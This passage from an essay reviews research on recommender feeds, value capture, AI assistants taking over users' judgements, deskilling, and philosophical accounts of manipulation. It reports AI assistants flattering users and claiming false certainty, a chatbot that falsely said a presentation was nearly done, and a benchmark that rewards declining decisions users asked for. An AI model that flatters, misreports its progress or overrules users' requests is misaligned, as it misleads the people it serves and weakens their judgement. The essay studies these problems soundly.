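Designers could instead use the preferences a person would have on reflection, with full information and no biases. This is attractive in principle, but somebody has to decide what those preferences are. A company that claimed to know them better than its users did could justify doing almost anything to those users.

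The most cautious standard allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person it could produce would prefer the influence to having no system. In Bob's case, this permits only leaving him alone. In the library case, it permits both recordings, assuming the alternative is silence, so it doesn't help choose between them.

These examples all assume that the designers know exactly what people want and how it will change, so more data or better surveys would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues are still fairly hopeful, because people without any theory of which preferences count manage to help friends and children whose preferences are changing.

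### Evidence from real feeds

Milli and colleagues studied the engagement-based ranking that Twitter was using in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

Users rated the tweets chosen for engagement slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement ranking also favoured tweets that expressed anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking, even though it selected political tweets that users rated lower.

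It isn't obvious that the answers are the better guide. People may describe the reader they would like to be, and a quick verdict on about twenty tweets in a row is hardly deep reflection. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed became less angry, but mainly by leaving out the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. (They had only those twenty or so tweets to work with, so a platform with millions might do better.)

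The audit compared feeds at a single point in time, so it shows a gap between engagement and stated preference but not whether anyone's preferences changed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested for change by randomly assigning 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, after Twitter had become X.

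Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged. Their views on policy and current events also moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to view the Ukrainian president negatively. Their party loyalties and feelings about the two parties did not measurably change.

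Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who already used it, which is consistent with an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram. Gauthier and colleagues' plausible explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was off. So a chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, because an algorithm may have helped to choose the accounts in it.

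This is good evidence that a deployed feed can change attitudes, though the people who switched to the algorithm had earlier left the default setting and may not be typical. It doesn't show user tampering in the stricter sense, which would require evidence that the system recommended conservative posts because changing people's views raised their later engagement. The system may have recommended those posts simply because they drew immediate clicks.

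*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a third field experiment, in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from users' responses to the campaign and changed what it showed them, and their engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, which the platform had not planned. The study suggests that such campaigns could also help a platform discover preferences its users already have. A lasting rise in engagement doesn't show whether the system discovered an existing taste or created a new one, because either would lead to more clicks.

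### Do such systems control attention?

Many critics make a stronger claim than any of these results support. They say that feeds and notifications take control of people's attention. White finds that they seldom state the argument in full, and he reconstructs it from four premises:

1. Things in a person's surroundings can capture her attention automatically.
2. She can't prevent this from happening.
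3. The persuasive design of apps and platforms captures attention in this way.
4. Losing control of one's attention over a long period is harmful.

The conclusion is that these technologies are harmful because they frequently make people lose control of their attention.

White first objects that this argument relies on an outdated division of attention into a voluntary kind, which follows a person's goals, and an involuntary kind, which bright or sudden things attract. Psychologists now think much of attention fits neither description. What people notice also depends on their mood, their motives and what has rewarded them before, so a buzzing phone alone doesn't determine what its owner attends to. He also objects that targeted advertising works too poorly to control anyone, for the reasons given earlier. Finally, he thinks the argument implies too much, because if nobody could help looking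 at a phone, it would make no sense to blame a parent who stares at one and ignores her child.

The objection about advertising has limited force against feeds, because people open them on purpose and feeds do hold them for longer. The point about psychology answers the second premise well, but it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that design can make attention harder to control. White himself cites an experiment in which people unknowingly learned to associate a colour with winning money, and the colour later slowed them down in a task where it was irrelevant. So past rewards can draw attention away from what a person is trying to do, although a brief delay in a laboratory is much less serious than losing an evening to a feed.

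### Value capture

White still thinks that automated influence does harm, and he explains how with the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture. In Nguyen's account, a person starts with rich and subtle values, then encounters a system that supplies a simplified version of them, often a number. The simplified version takes over in her reasoning and motivation, and her life gets worse.

In Nguyen's examples, a Fitbit owner begins by caring about health and ends by caring about steps, and a Twitter user who hoped to make friends comes to obsess over followers and retweets. The bedtime app could easily have the same effect. If it scores each night's sleep out of 100, a user who wanted more patience with her children may, after six months, check her score before deciding whether she feels rested.

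White argues that value capture can lead to what Nguyen calls value collapse. People pay attention to what they value, so a person with one very clear measure has little motive to look beyond it, though she could, and may miss experiences that would show her what it leaves out. This account is more plausible than the control argument because it doesn't require any single message to have a strong effect. It also applies to companies. White notes that developers of mental-health apps often measure success by downloads and time spent in the app, which are poor measures of whether anyone feels better. A company that counts plays may fail to notice that a user is still tired, and so may the user if she is counting points.

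Value capture is an especially relevant complaint about well-designed technology because it can apply even when the sleep score is accurate and the company publishes the formula, targets nobody and hides nothing. Disclosure doesn't help much, since the user already knows that the score is only a score.

But the fourth step doesn't follow from the other three. Someone who had never thought about exercise has no rich idea of fitness to lose, and she may acquire one by counting steps. White accepts that value capture is not always harmful. The evidence that it is common is also thin. He cites research on people who find ways to drive up a step counter without exercising. This looks like a number replacing its purpose, but some of them may just have enjoyed working out how to cheat. His main experimental support is the colour study, which he concedes somewhat conflates reward with value.

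### Growth or interference

Suppose a friend takes you to the opera and you are bored, but she takes you twice more and you end up loving it. You would have chosen to stay at home at first, but now you are grateful that she took you. The bedtime user's taste for serials and Bob's taste for conspiracy theories have the same structure. Carroll and colleagues remark that a different story with the same mathematics as Bob's could make the influence seem desirable. The difference between growth and interference must therefore lie in details that the reward totals leave out.

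One such detail is which qualities the person has come to enjoy. Opera lovers can usually say what they have learned to hear. If the bedtime user likes the detective and the narrator's voice, her taste is her own in much the same way. If she can say only that she always plays the next episode, there is more reason to doubt that the taste is her own.

It also matters whether she can go back. Once the serial scores 0.9, a system that offers only the highest-scoring recording will never offer the rain again. Her records will then seem to confirm that she prefers serials, although she hasn't had the chance to choose anything else for months. Bob is worse off, because his new beliefs give him reasons to distrust anyone who might talk him out of them.

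The friend's motive seems to matter too. She wanted you to enjoy the opera, while the recommender only selects changes that raise its score, whether they broaden a person's tastes or narrow them. This is a strong reason to worry about what such a system will do to millions of people, but a weaker reason to doubt a particular result, since someone who discovers opera through an algorithm can love it just as much.

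Some researchers would avoid these judgements by limiting how far a system may change anyone. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping each shift in a person's preferences and the total shift over a given period, both measured against how her preferences would have developed under a baseline system. The caps would slow Bob's conversion, but they would equally slow a student who had signed up for a literature course to change her taste, unless she could raise them herself. Users can also protect themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) presents a mathematical model of people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting too far. But people can do this only if they suspect they are drifting, and most changes in taste feel to them like finding out what they like.

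A modest remedy for the bedtime app would be to keep offering the rain alongside the serial, even if that means fewer plays. If the user has been offered both for a month, still picks the serial and can say what she likes about it, it is hard to see how the app has violated her agency.

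## Systems that decide for people who ask them to

A user who is tired of choosing between rain sounds and a detective serial can ask the bedtime app to choose for her. If this goes well, she may ask its chatbot for more help. One evening she has it write a message to her sister cancelling Sunday lunch. A week later she asks whether it was selfish to cancel, and the chatbot says no. After a year she can't start an awkward message without its help, or decide whether she has behaved badly without asking it.

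The chatbot has hidden nothing and never pressed her. Each time, she asked for a judgement and adopted it. If her agency has suffered, it is because she no longer makes these judgements herself. Someone who writes to her own sister has to work out how sorry she is and what she will offer instead, and she may realise while writing that she would rather go to lunch. The chatbot's user gets a good message but loses that chance to find out what she thinks. People who get less practice at this may become worse at it, which gives them more reason to ask the chatbot.

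### Tasks, value judgements and the way back

A user who has already decided to cancel lunch with her sister and asks for a polite way to say so is handing over a task. If she asks whether the lunch matters more than sleep, she is handing over a value judgement, and the answer may become her aim. Losing the ability to do either herself is a separate problem that develops slowly. She could forget how to write a difficult message without ever having asked for a moral verdict, or ask for a verdict once and ignore it.

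People seem to make similar distinctions themselves. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should do, how closely they should stay involved, how much the AI should lead, and who should have authority over important decisions. They also wanted to keep taking part in some activities for the experience. Someone might let software book a holiday but want to plan the route herself because she enjoys it.

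An AI agent could do the work and stop for approval at points the user has chosen, but approval can be a formality. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that keeping the final choice over whether to use something an AI has made does not by itself give a person control over the action it carries out. For example, a user might skim a message that an AI has drafted to her sister and press "send" without noticing that it promises a visit she doesn't want to make.

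### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such patterns in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week in December 2025. (Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.) By their definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

1. she has inaccurate beliefs about reality;
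2. her value judgements are not true to her own values;
3. her actions don't fit her values.

They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince him that the forest is only degraded scrubland. Or he might know what the forest is but give in to pressure to put economic needs first. Or he might know what it is and care about it, but be short of time and ask an AI to draft a public comment that then fails to express his position.

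The definition concerns what happens to a person, not what he is capable of. The man with the bad comment could still have written a good one, so he lost some autonomy on this occasion but none of his agency. The condition about beliefs matters less here than the other two. When Claude distorted someone's picture of reality, it mostly did so by flattering them or claiming a certainty it couldn't have. An assistant that confirms a user's suspicion that the government is stalking her is not well designed. But a well-designed assistant can write a message or give a moral verdict exactly as the user asked.

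A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They give the example of a doctor who controls her patient's access to medicines and much of what he understands about his own health. This control creates the potential for disempowerment even if she always acts as he would want.

A Claude model rated the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a validation sample, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient test on so short a scale. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a service with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in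 more than one in 10,000 conversations.

The rates depended heavily on the subject. Counting moderate cases as well, the researchers flagged about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health and wellness, and fewer than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

When people delegated actions to Claude, it most often wrote complete scripts. In one group of conversations, people asked what to say to someone they were romantically interested in, and Claude gave them the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying. They seemed to send the messages with few changes and came back for the next one. In another group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it. They wrote things like "it wasn't me"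 and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

This is the study's best evidence that delegation can go wrong by the user's own standards, but it is hard to interpret because people also regret messages they write alone. Many of these messages led to rejection or a quarrel, which gave the senders a motive to disown them. If the same words had got a warm reply, the sender might have thought Claude had expressed her feelings perfectly.

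Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had actually acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations and adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They found no such signs for value judgements. All three figures are probably too low, because the researchers could count a case only if the user gave some sign of it in the same conversation. Someone who adopts Claude's verdict on her marriage and comes to think of it as her own would give no such sign.

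The transcripts also can't show what would have happened without Claude. A person who asked for a script might otherwise have written something better, asked a friend, or said nothing and regretted it. And because the researchers looked at single conversations, they couldn't tell whether anyone gradually lost the ability to write their own messages. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. But the mix of people who gave ratings may have changed over that year, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles.

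### What a thumbs-up measures

That separate set contained more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whether it involved beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Companies often call a product well designed because its users like it. We have already seen that contented people may lack autonomy and that a mild dark pattern can leave people calm, so approval can fail to detect a problem. When people ask a system to decide for them, they may even prefer the system that reduces their agency more. A company that tested two versions of an assistant and kept the one with more thumbs-ups could end up with the one that took over more of its users' judgements.

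Users gave well-below-average ratings when they had acted against their values or judgement. This is weak evidence that ratings reveal such cases, because the researchers often identified them by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation naturally rate it badly. Users who had come to believe something false and acted on it gave above-average ratings. So approval seems to depend on whether people have noticed a problem, and they usually rate a conversation before they have had much chance to notice one.

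One innocent explanation may be that people were rating how much help they got, and a complete script for a job interview is more help than three questions to think about. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. For some, the chatbot tended to affirm what they had done, about as often as leading commercial systems do. These people rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than the others did, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments where participants imagined being a person in a conflict whom others had judged to be in the wrong. Yet participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted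 the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

These experiments are good evidence that people can prefer an assistant that makes their judgement worse. But flattery is a fault that a designer could remove, and the experiments do not show that people prefer to let an honest assistant judge for them.

It is also unclear whether training on approval makes assistants take over more decisions. Many companies train them with a preference model, software that predicts which of several answers people would like best. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each with Claude, and used a preference model to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked at random, so the preference model neither worsened the problem much nor corrected it.

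### Should an assistant refuse to decide?

Another approach is to score what assistants do instead of how users feel about it. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours they think support human agency. Each model answered 500 simulated requests per behaviour, and another language model marked the answers by deducting points for specified faults.

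| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Respecting a user's unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, when it costs money | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Pointing out a false statement that the user hasn't asked about | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leaving a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage Learning | Guiding a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
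| Maintain Social Boundaries | Declining to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asking for crucial information that is missing | 24.2% |

The test on important decisions is closest to the bedtime chatbot. A simulated user asks the model to make a life decision for her, such as whether to quit her job, and says she will act on the answer. She also gives a reason why the model should decide, such as being too stressed. Sturgeon and colleagues think that deciding for her could reduce her "sourcehood", the extent to which she is the ultimate source of her actions. Anthropic's models scored 59.5% on average and xAI's 17.8%. A typical answer expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action.

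A model can score highly on this test only by declining to do what the user asked. Declining may be wise when she has been using the model for thirty seconds and wants to resign tonight. But if she has thought about the job for months, finds the arguments evenly balanced and wants somebody to break the tie, a model that hands the question back overrules her decision about how to decide. A choice to take advice can be her own, just as a choice to toss a coin can.

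Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat their benchmark's scores as targets, and note that some users may reasonably prefer assistants that score lower. The people they recruited to mark a sample of answers disagreed a good deal with one another. The benchmark usefully shows how much assistants differ, but a company that maximised its score would be replacing its users' approval with the researchers' view of agency.

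Relying on experts is ordinary, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not disempowering in itself. People seem quite ready to defer to AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,302 British adults talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. More than 60% did so even when the advice was high-stakes.

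Some of this may just be a readiness to say yes, since 59.5% of a control group who had chatted about hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. People who follow advice may also have thought it over and agreed with it. But the personal advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the chat about hobbies. Although one short conversation may be too little to produce such a gain, the result does not support the idea that users defer because the advice works.

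Deferring to a doctor is reasonable because she knows what a treatment is likely to do. But she has no similar expertise in how much pain an extra year of life is worth to her patients, so a good doctor asks them. Similarly, a chatbot may have far more information about employment law than its user, but that information doesn't determine how much the user should care about a secure income.

People can sometimes reasonably defer to others on questions of value. A religious woman may ask her priest whether she should forgive her brother, and do as he says. She knows the priest's values and chose him as an adviser because she shares them. But a chatbot's user can rarely say whose values she is adopting. The chatbot would help her more by first telling her what seems to matter to her, based on what she has said, and what someone who disagreed might say. She could then ask for a recommendation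 and judge whether it suited her.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

Sharma and colleagues also argue that losing a skill disempowers people only when the skill is integral to seeing the world accurately, judging by their own values or acting on those values. A sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered by that loss.

By that standard, many people could safely forget how to word a polite message as long as they could still tell whether a message expresses what they mean, an ability they need to delegate messages at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Delegating part of a task can save effort and improve the result while the user keeps control of the evaluation. Only long-term studies could show when this turns into harmful displacement.

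People may lose the ability to evaluate work once they stop doing it. Editors can judge novels they couldn't write, but most learned to do so by reading closely for years. A person who has never written a difficult message may not notice that a chatbot's version is colder than she feels.

Short experiments show that AI help can leave people worse at doing the work themselves. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fifteen fraction problems. Some people had an AI assistant for the first twelve and lost it without warning for the last three. On those three, they solved 57% of the problems and skipped 20%, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74% and skipped 11%.

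That experiment probably exaggerated the difference, because its exclusion rules removed more weak participants from the group without AI. A larger second experiment fixed this, and the gap shrank: people who had used AI solved 71% of the problems, against 77% for those who hadn't. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically clear. Results also varied with how people had used the assistant. Those who mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who mainly asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use it, so other differences between them could explain this. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) likewise concludes that deskilling depends on how people use AI, not just on whether they have it.

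Participants in these experiments missed ten minutes of practice rather than losing a skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, is more relevant to taking a task back. It found that judging people by their results with AI would systematically overestimate how well they did on their own afterwards. Someone who judges her ability by her assisted work may therefore not know that she has anything to recover until the help is gone.

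The best-known evidence from working life is a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, compared with 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes this as one contested study. The study covered only nineteen doctors, the patients differed before and after, and the doctors found about as many advanced growths as before. The evidence for lasting skill loss is still weak, and none of this research tested whether people get worse at deciding what they care about.

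### What people do with the time

Delegation can also free people for things that matter more to them. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2025 interviews with 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. (Google funded the research and employed several of the researchers.) Participants commonly said AI had made them more able to shape their lives. A budgeting worker in Singapore took two-hour lunches with her colleagues instead of rushing back to her desk. The parent of an autistic child learned enough to judge whether the clinicians were good.

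The lunches are a strong example because the worker gave up something she didn't value for something she did, and could name both. The parent, by contrast, used AI to become a better judge of experts instead of leaving the judgement to them.

This sense of greater agency affected how people used AI, often more than accuracy did. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make it herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had done far more for her overall, including helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult.

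Beacock and colleagues caution that some of these gains may be illusory or may reduce people's abilities later. Some participants worried about this too. One caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". Another, who had doubted herself long before she used AI, kept redrafting her work emails with ChatGPT because she assumed anything it wrote was better than what she could write.

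Participants with little confidence in their own judgement often deferred more to the chatbot. If this holds generally, the people who hand over the most decisions will tend to be the ones who most need practice trusting their own judgement. The study can't establish that, since it was small and recruited heavy users. But it gives designers a reason to worry about assistants that treat every request for a decision the same way.

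### When better advice leaves everyone knowing less

Delegating decisions might benefit each person but leave people collectively worse off. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of how this could happen. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own case. An investor, for example, has to understand bonds and know how much risk she can bear.

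People who work out a problem for themselves usually also learn things that are useful to others. The MIT Stone Center, which studies inequality and the future of work, gives the example of an engineer who tracks down a rare bug in her own software and posts the solution on a public forum. She does all the work, but most of the benefit of the post goes to other people. If an AI agent fixes the bug for her, she is better off, but the solution doesn't get posted. As more people rely on agents this way, general knowledge goes out of date and nobody replaces it.

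The model measures long-run welfare roughly as follows:

welfare = *a* × *G*(*X*) + *b* × *G*(*X*) × *G*(*Y*) − cost of learning

*X* is the precision of the community's general knowledge, and *Y* is the precision of what a person knows about her own case, including the AI's advice. *G* rises from 0 towards 1 as knowledge becomes more precise, and *a* and *b* are fixed weights. *G*(*X*) appears in both positive terms, so if general knowledge disappears, even perfect personal advice is worth nothing.

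Better advice can do net damage, as in this example with invented numbers. If *G*(*X*) is 0.9 and *G*(*Y*) is 0.5, their product is 0.45. A more accurate AI might raise *G*(*Y*) to 0.9. But if people then study so much less that *G*(*X*) falls to 0.4, the product is only 0.36, and the first term has fallen too. The effort people save may not make up for the loss.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, welfare eventually falls as AI advice becomes more accurate, although modest accuracy can raise it. The severity of the harm depends on how sharply people reduce their effort to learn when the return to learning falls. If a 1% fall in that return reduces effort by more than 4%, general knowledge eventually disappears once accuracy passes a certain level, however much there was at the start. If people respond less sharply, as they might in a profession with compulsory training,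 general knowledge shrinks but survives.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical cohorts that don't overlap, so the old never teach the young. The basic model also assumes that all new general knowledge comes from human effort, although AI has already helped scientists design new proteins. Acemoglu and colleagues show that some general knowledge survives if AI can add to it without human help. They also cite evidence that activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow has fallen because people ask AI instead. That fits the model, though a forum could lose thousands of repeated questions without losing much knowledge.

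The model still matters for judging well-designed systems, because the damage it describes comes from accuracy rather than from a fault. But it doesn't show that the engineer's AI wronged her. She asked for a fix and got a good one. The loss falls on people who will later look for an answer that nobody posted and be less able to tell whether an AI's advice is good.

One remedy the MIT Stone Center describes is a temporary moratorium on AI agents, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. This would deliberately give people worse advice than they could have had, so that they keep learning for everyone else's benefit. Someone who had asked for help with a serious illness could fairly object. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always raise welfare and make collapse less likely, and they don't require anyone to get a worse answer. For example, the engineer's AI could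 offer to post her solution on the forum.

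## Whether a wrong remains when the user benefits and agrees

Suppose the makers of the quiet bedtime app tell their users that, for two years, it has sent each person's prompt at the minute when that person was most likely to give in. Most users don't mind. They had asked for help getting to bed, they sleep forty minutes longer than before, and they say they would have agreed to the method if asked. One user is furious, although she sleeps better too and can't name anything she has lost. Several philosophers have made arguments that suggest she has nothing to complain about.

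### The case that nothing is left over

In a 2005 article discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Buss accepts that we sometimes have a duty not to manipulate or deceive one another, but she argues that "this has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Her first reason is that manipulators usually depend on people's choices rather than taking them away. For example, the prompt at 10:50 works only if the user decides to put down her phone.

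Buss's second reason is that an autonomous person who thought about it would not reject all manipulative influence. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate through behaviour we could fairly call manipulative. Someone may wait an hour before answering a message to avoid seeming too keen, and few of us would want a courtship without any of this.

The encyclopedia suggests two replies. The first is to adopt a broader notion of autonomy, under which false beliefs and pressure reduce people's autonomy by making it harder for them to achieve the ends they have chosen. This counts against the deceptive app, but it doesn't support the furious user's complaint, because she now achieves her end more often. The second reply is that manipulation isn't wrongful if it is of a kind an autonomous person would accept. This may be true, but it makes the wrong depend on what people would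 accept, and most of the quiet app's users say they would have accepted the timing.

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation is not even pro tanto wrong, because none of the features that might make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also argues that it isn't inherently bad, since people need it as a "social lubricant". For example, a host may calm a shy guest by seating him beside an easy talker and steering the conversation to a subject the guest loves, without giving him any reason to be calm. The encyclopedia reports that Cohen counts this sort of thing as manipulation, and it is hard to see anything bad in it.

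Cohen's conclusion is about manipulation in general, so it doesn't show that any particular app is blameless. Even according to the description of his book (Cohen, 2025), manipulation is often morally bad. A feature missing from some cases may be present in others, so we have to examine each one. The host also differs from the company in an important way, because her guest will be a host next month and can do the same for her. The app's user never gets to choose the minute at which the company is most likely to give in.

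Noggle's theory also supports the company's side. He thinks manipulation works by inducing mistakes and is bad because mistakes are bad. If so, a prompt that keeps someone from the mistake of staying up has nothing bad about it. The encyclopedia raises the question of whether this does justice to how people experience manipulation, since they often feel violated by it. But the furious user's feeling of violation isn't enough to show that she was wronged, since the other users don't share it.

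The encyclopedia also discusses Sophie Gibert's view that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. On this view, a user who complains of manipulation should be able to say which right was infringed. The user still has her money, and the company hasn't lied to her. She could say that it violated her privacy by recording her lapses, but the open app keeps the same records. A right not to have others secretly influence her decisions would fit the case exactly, but according to the encyclopedia, appealing to such a right is ad hoc unless we have independent reason to think it exists.

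### Unavoidable framing and the crowded train

Some defenders of nudges argue that deliberate framing can't be manipulative when some framing is unavoidable. A surgeon describing an operation has to say that 90% of patients survive it, that 10% die, or both in some order. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation when they hear about survival. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, thinks it is pointless to object to nudging as such, because even nature and the weather nudge people. The bedtime app likewise has to send its prompt at some particular time.

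The encyclopedia responds with an example. Jones is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview, and a rival for the job is in the same car. The passengers are packed so tightly that they can't help bumping into each other. Jones takes advantage of this to bump his rival out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Someone was bound to jostle the rival during the journey, but that obviously doesn't excuse Jones.

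The simple form of the argument fails in this story. The app must send its prompt at some minute, but the company doesn't have to choose that minute from a record of the user's lapses. It could use the bedtime she typed in. Sunstein (2025) doesn't rely on the simple form. In *Defining Manipulation*, he points out that anyone who describes a risk has to frame it somehow, but he still thinks that some frames are manipulative. His example is an official who warns that a risk will triple, when it would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. He makes a similar point about supermarkets, which must have some layout but can design it to produce impulse purchases.

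However, the story is weaker evidence about helpful influence, because Jones's shove is wrong mainly in making his rival late. Suppose instead that he sees a woman dozing and knows from her phone call that the next stop is hers. When the train lurches, he lets himself fall against her a little harder than necessary, and she wakes up in time. He has used the crowding deliberately and in secret, and most people in her position would thank him if they knew. A few might wish he had tapped them on the shoulder and spoken to them. Their complaint would be very small, but it would be the same kind as the furious user's.

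### What outsiders know

Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, distinguishes two reasons for thinking manipulation wrong. The first is Kantian, based on Immanuel Kant's view that we must never treat people merely as means. Manipulation is wrong on this view because it deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The second is welfarist, based on how well people's lives go. Manipulation is wrong on this view because it replaces the choices of the people affected, who probably know most about their own lives, with those of outsiders, who are likely to lack critical information.

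Sunstein tells a story about his parents that shows how both grounds can apply to one act. While his father was in hospital, his mother learned that he had a brain tumour and about a year to live, but she told him the doctors had found nothing serious. Sunstein says he doesn't know whether she was wrong. A Kantian could object to the lie even if it gave his father a happier year. A welfarist would have to ask whether it did, and whether his father, had he known, would have spent the year differently in a way nobody else could have guessed.

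The welfarist objection to manipulation is therefore that it is likely to leave people worse off. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) says that on welfarist grounds the norm against manipulation can be seen as a rule of thumb. Rules of thumb have exceptions, so a welfarist who was sure that an influence had left someone better off would not object to it.

The quiet app's users chose the goal themselves, and the company's record of their lapses is more accurate than their memories. This makes the app look like an exception, but the company doesn't know how much a particular evening matters to a user. One user gets her prompt ten minutes after she stops texting her sister. Perhaps she stopped because the sister, who is getting divorced, has gone to put her children to bed and will be back at eleven. The user knows this and would ordinarily ignore the prompt, but the app sends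 it at the minute when she is least likely to do so.

How much this matters depends on why she gives in at that minute. If she usually gives in because the conversation is over and she has nothing better to do, her own knowledge is guiding her and the timing is merely convenient. If she gives in because she is worn out and would agree to anything, the timing keeps her knowledge out of the decision. The second case would worry even some welfarists. In *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation* (2016), the psychologist Jonathan Baron thinks manipulation is bad because it is meant to prevent open-minded reflection that serves a person's goals, or the choice she would make after it.

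The company can't tell from average sleep which explanation is right, but it could send some prompts at random minutes and ask users the next morning whether they were glad to have stopped when they did. If they were glad less often after the well-timed prompts than after the random ones, the app would be getting them to bed partly on evenings when they had good reason to stay up.

### Lost autonomy

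A critic who isn't a welfarist can say that the user lost some autonomy, however well she slept. Benn and Lazar say that manipulation involves undermining someone's decision-making power, which is roughly her ability to choose among her options, given what she believes, in ways that advance her goals. The user's goal was to go to bed earlier, so by this definition her better sleep is evidence that she lost little autonomy. If the app had also secretly got her to give up coffee, that might have been just as good for her, but she had never made it a goal. The company would then have to argue that the benefit outweighed the loss of autonomy.

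Sunstein (2026) argues in *Ethical Nudging* that autonomy sometimes requires nudges, partly because they let people save their limited time and attention for what matters most to them. A user who no longer struggles every night over whether to watch another episode may well feel more in charge of her life.

This doesn't fully answer Susser and colleagues, who object that a person under hidden influence doesn't understand why she acts as she does. Consent given beforehand can answer that objection. Suppose a man arriving at a party gives the host his car keys and tells her not to return them if he has been drinking. When she refuses to return them at midnight, she isn't taking away his autonomy, because she is carrying out his own decision. But he knew what he was agreeing to, whereas the quiet app's users agreed to evening prompts without being told that their lapses would determine the timing.

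Most of the open app's users have probably never looked at the settings page, and those people have agreed to no more than the quiet app's users have. Unlike the quiet app's users, though, they can find out about the timing and stop it. If the company wanted their consent, it would have to ask them at sign-up, in a sentence or two, whether it may learn when they tend to give in and send the prompt then. It should probably ask again from time to time, because a user's circumstances may change, for example if they have a baby.

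Approval given afterwards is harder to interpret. The users who shrugged have heard how the prompts work and still endorse how they came to go to bed, which is roughly what the authenticity condition for autonomy requires. But an influence can also produce the approval that seems to justify it. Alice, for example, was truly satisfied after her assistant had soothed away her worries about health.

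A little arithmetic shows why such satisfaction proves so little. Suppose we think there is an even chance that some influence served a person's own aims. If it did, there is a 90% chance that she will approve of it, and if it didn't, a 30% chance. When she approves, the probability that it served her aims rises from 50% to 75%:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

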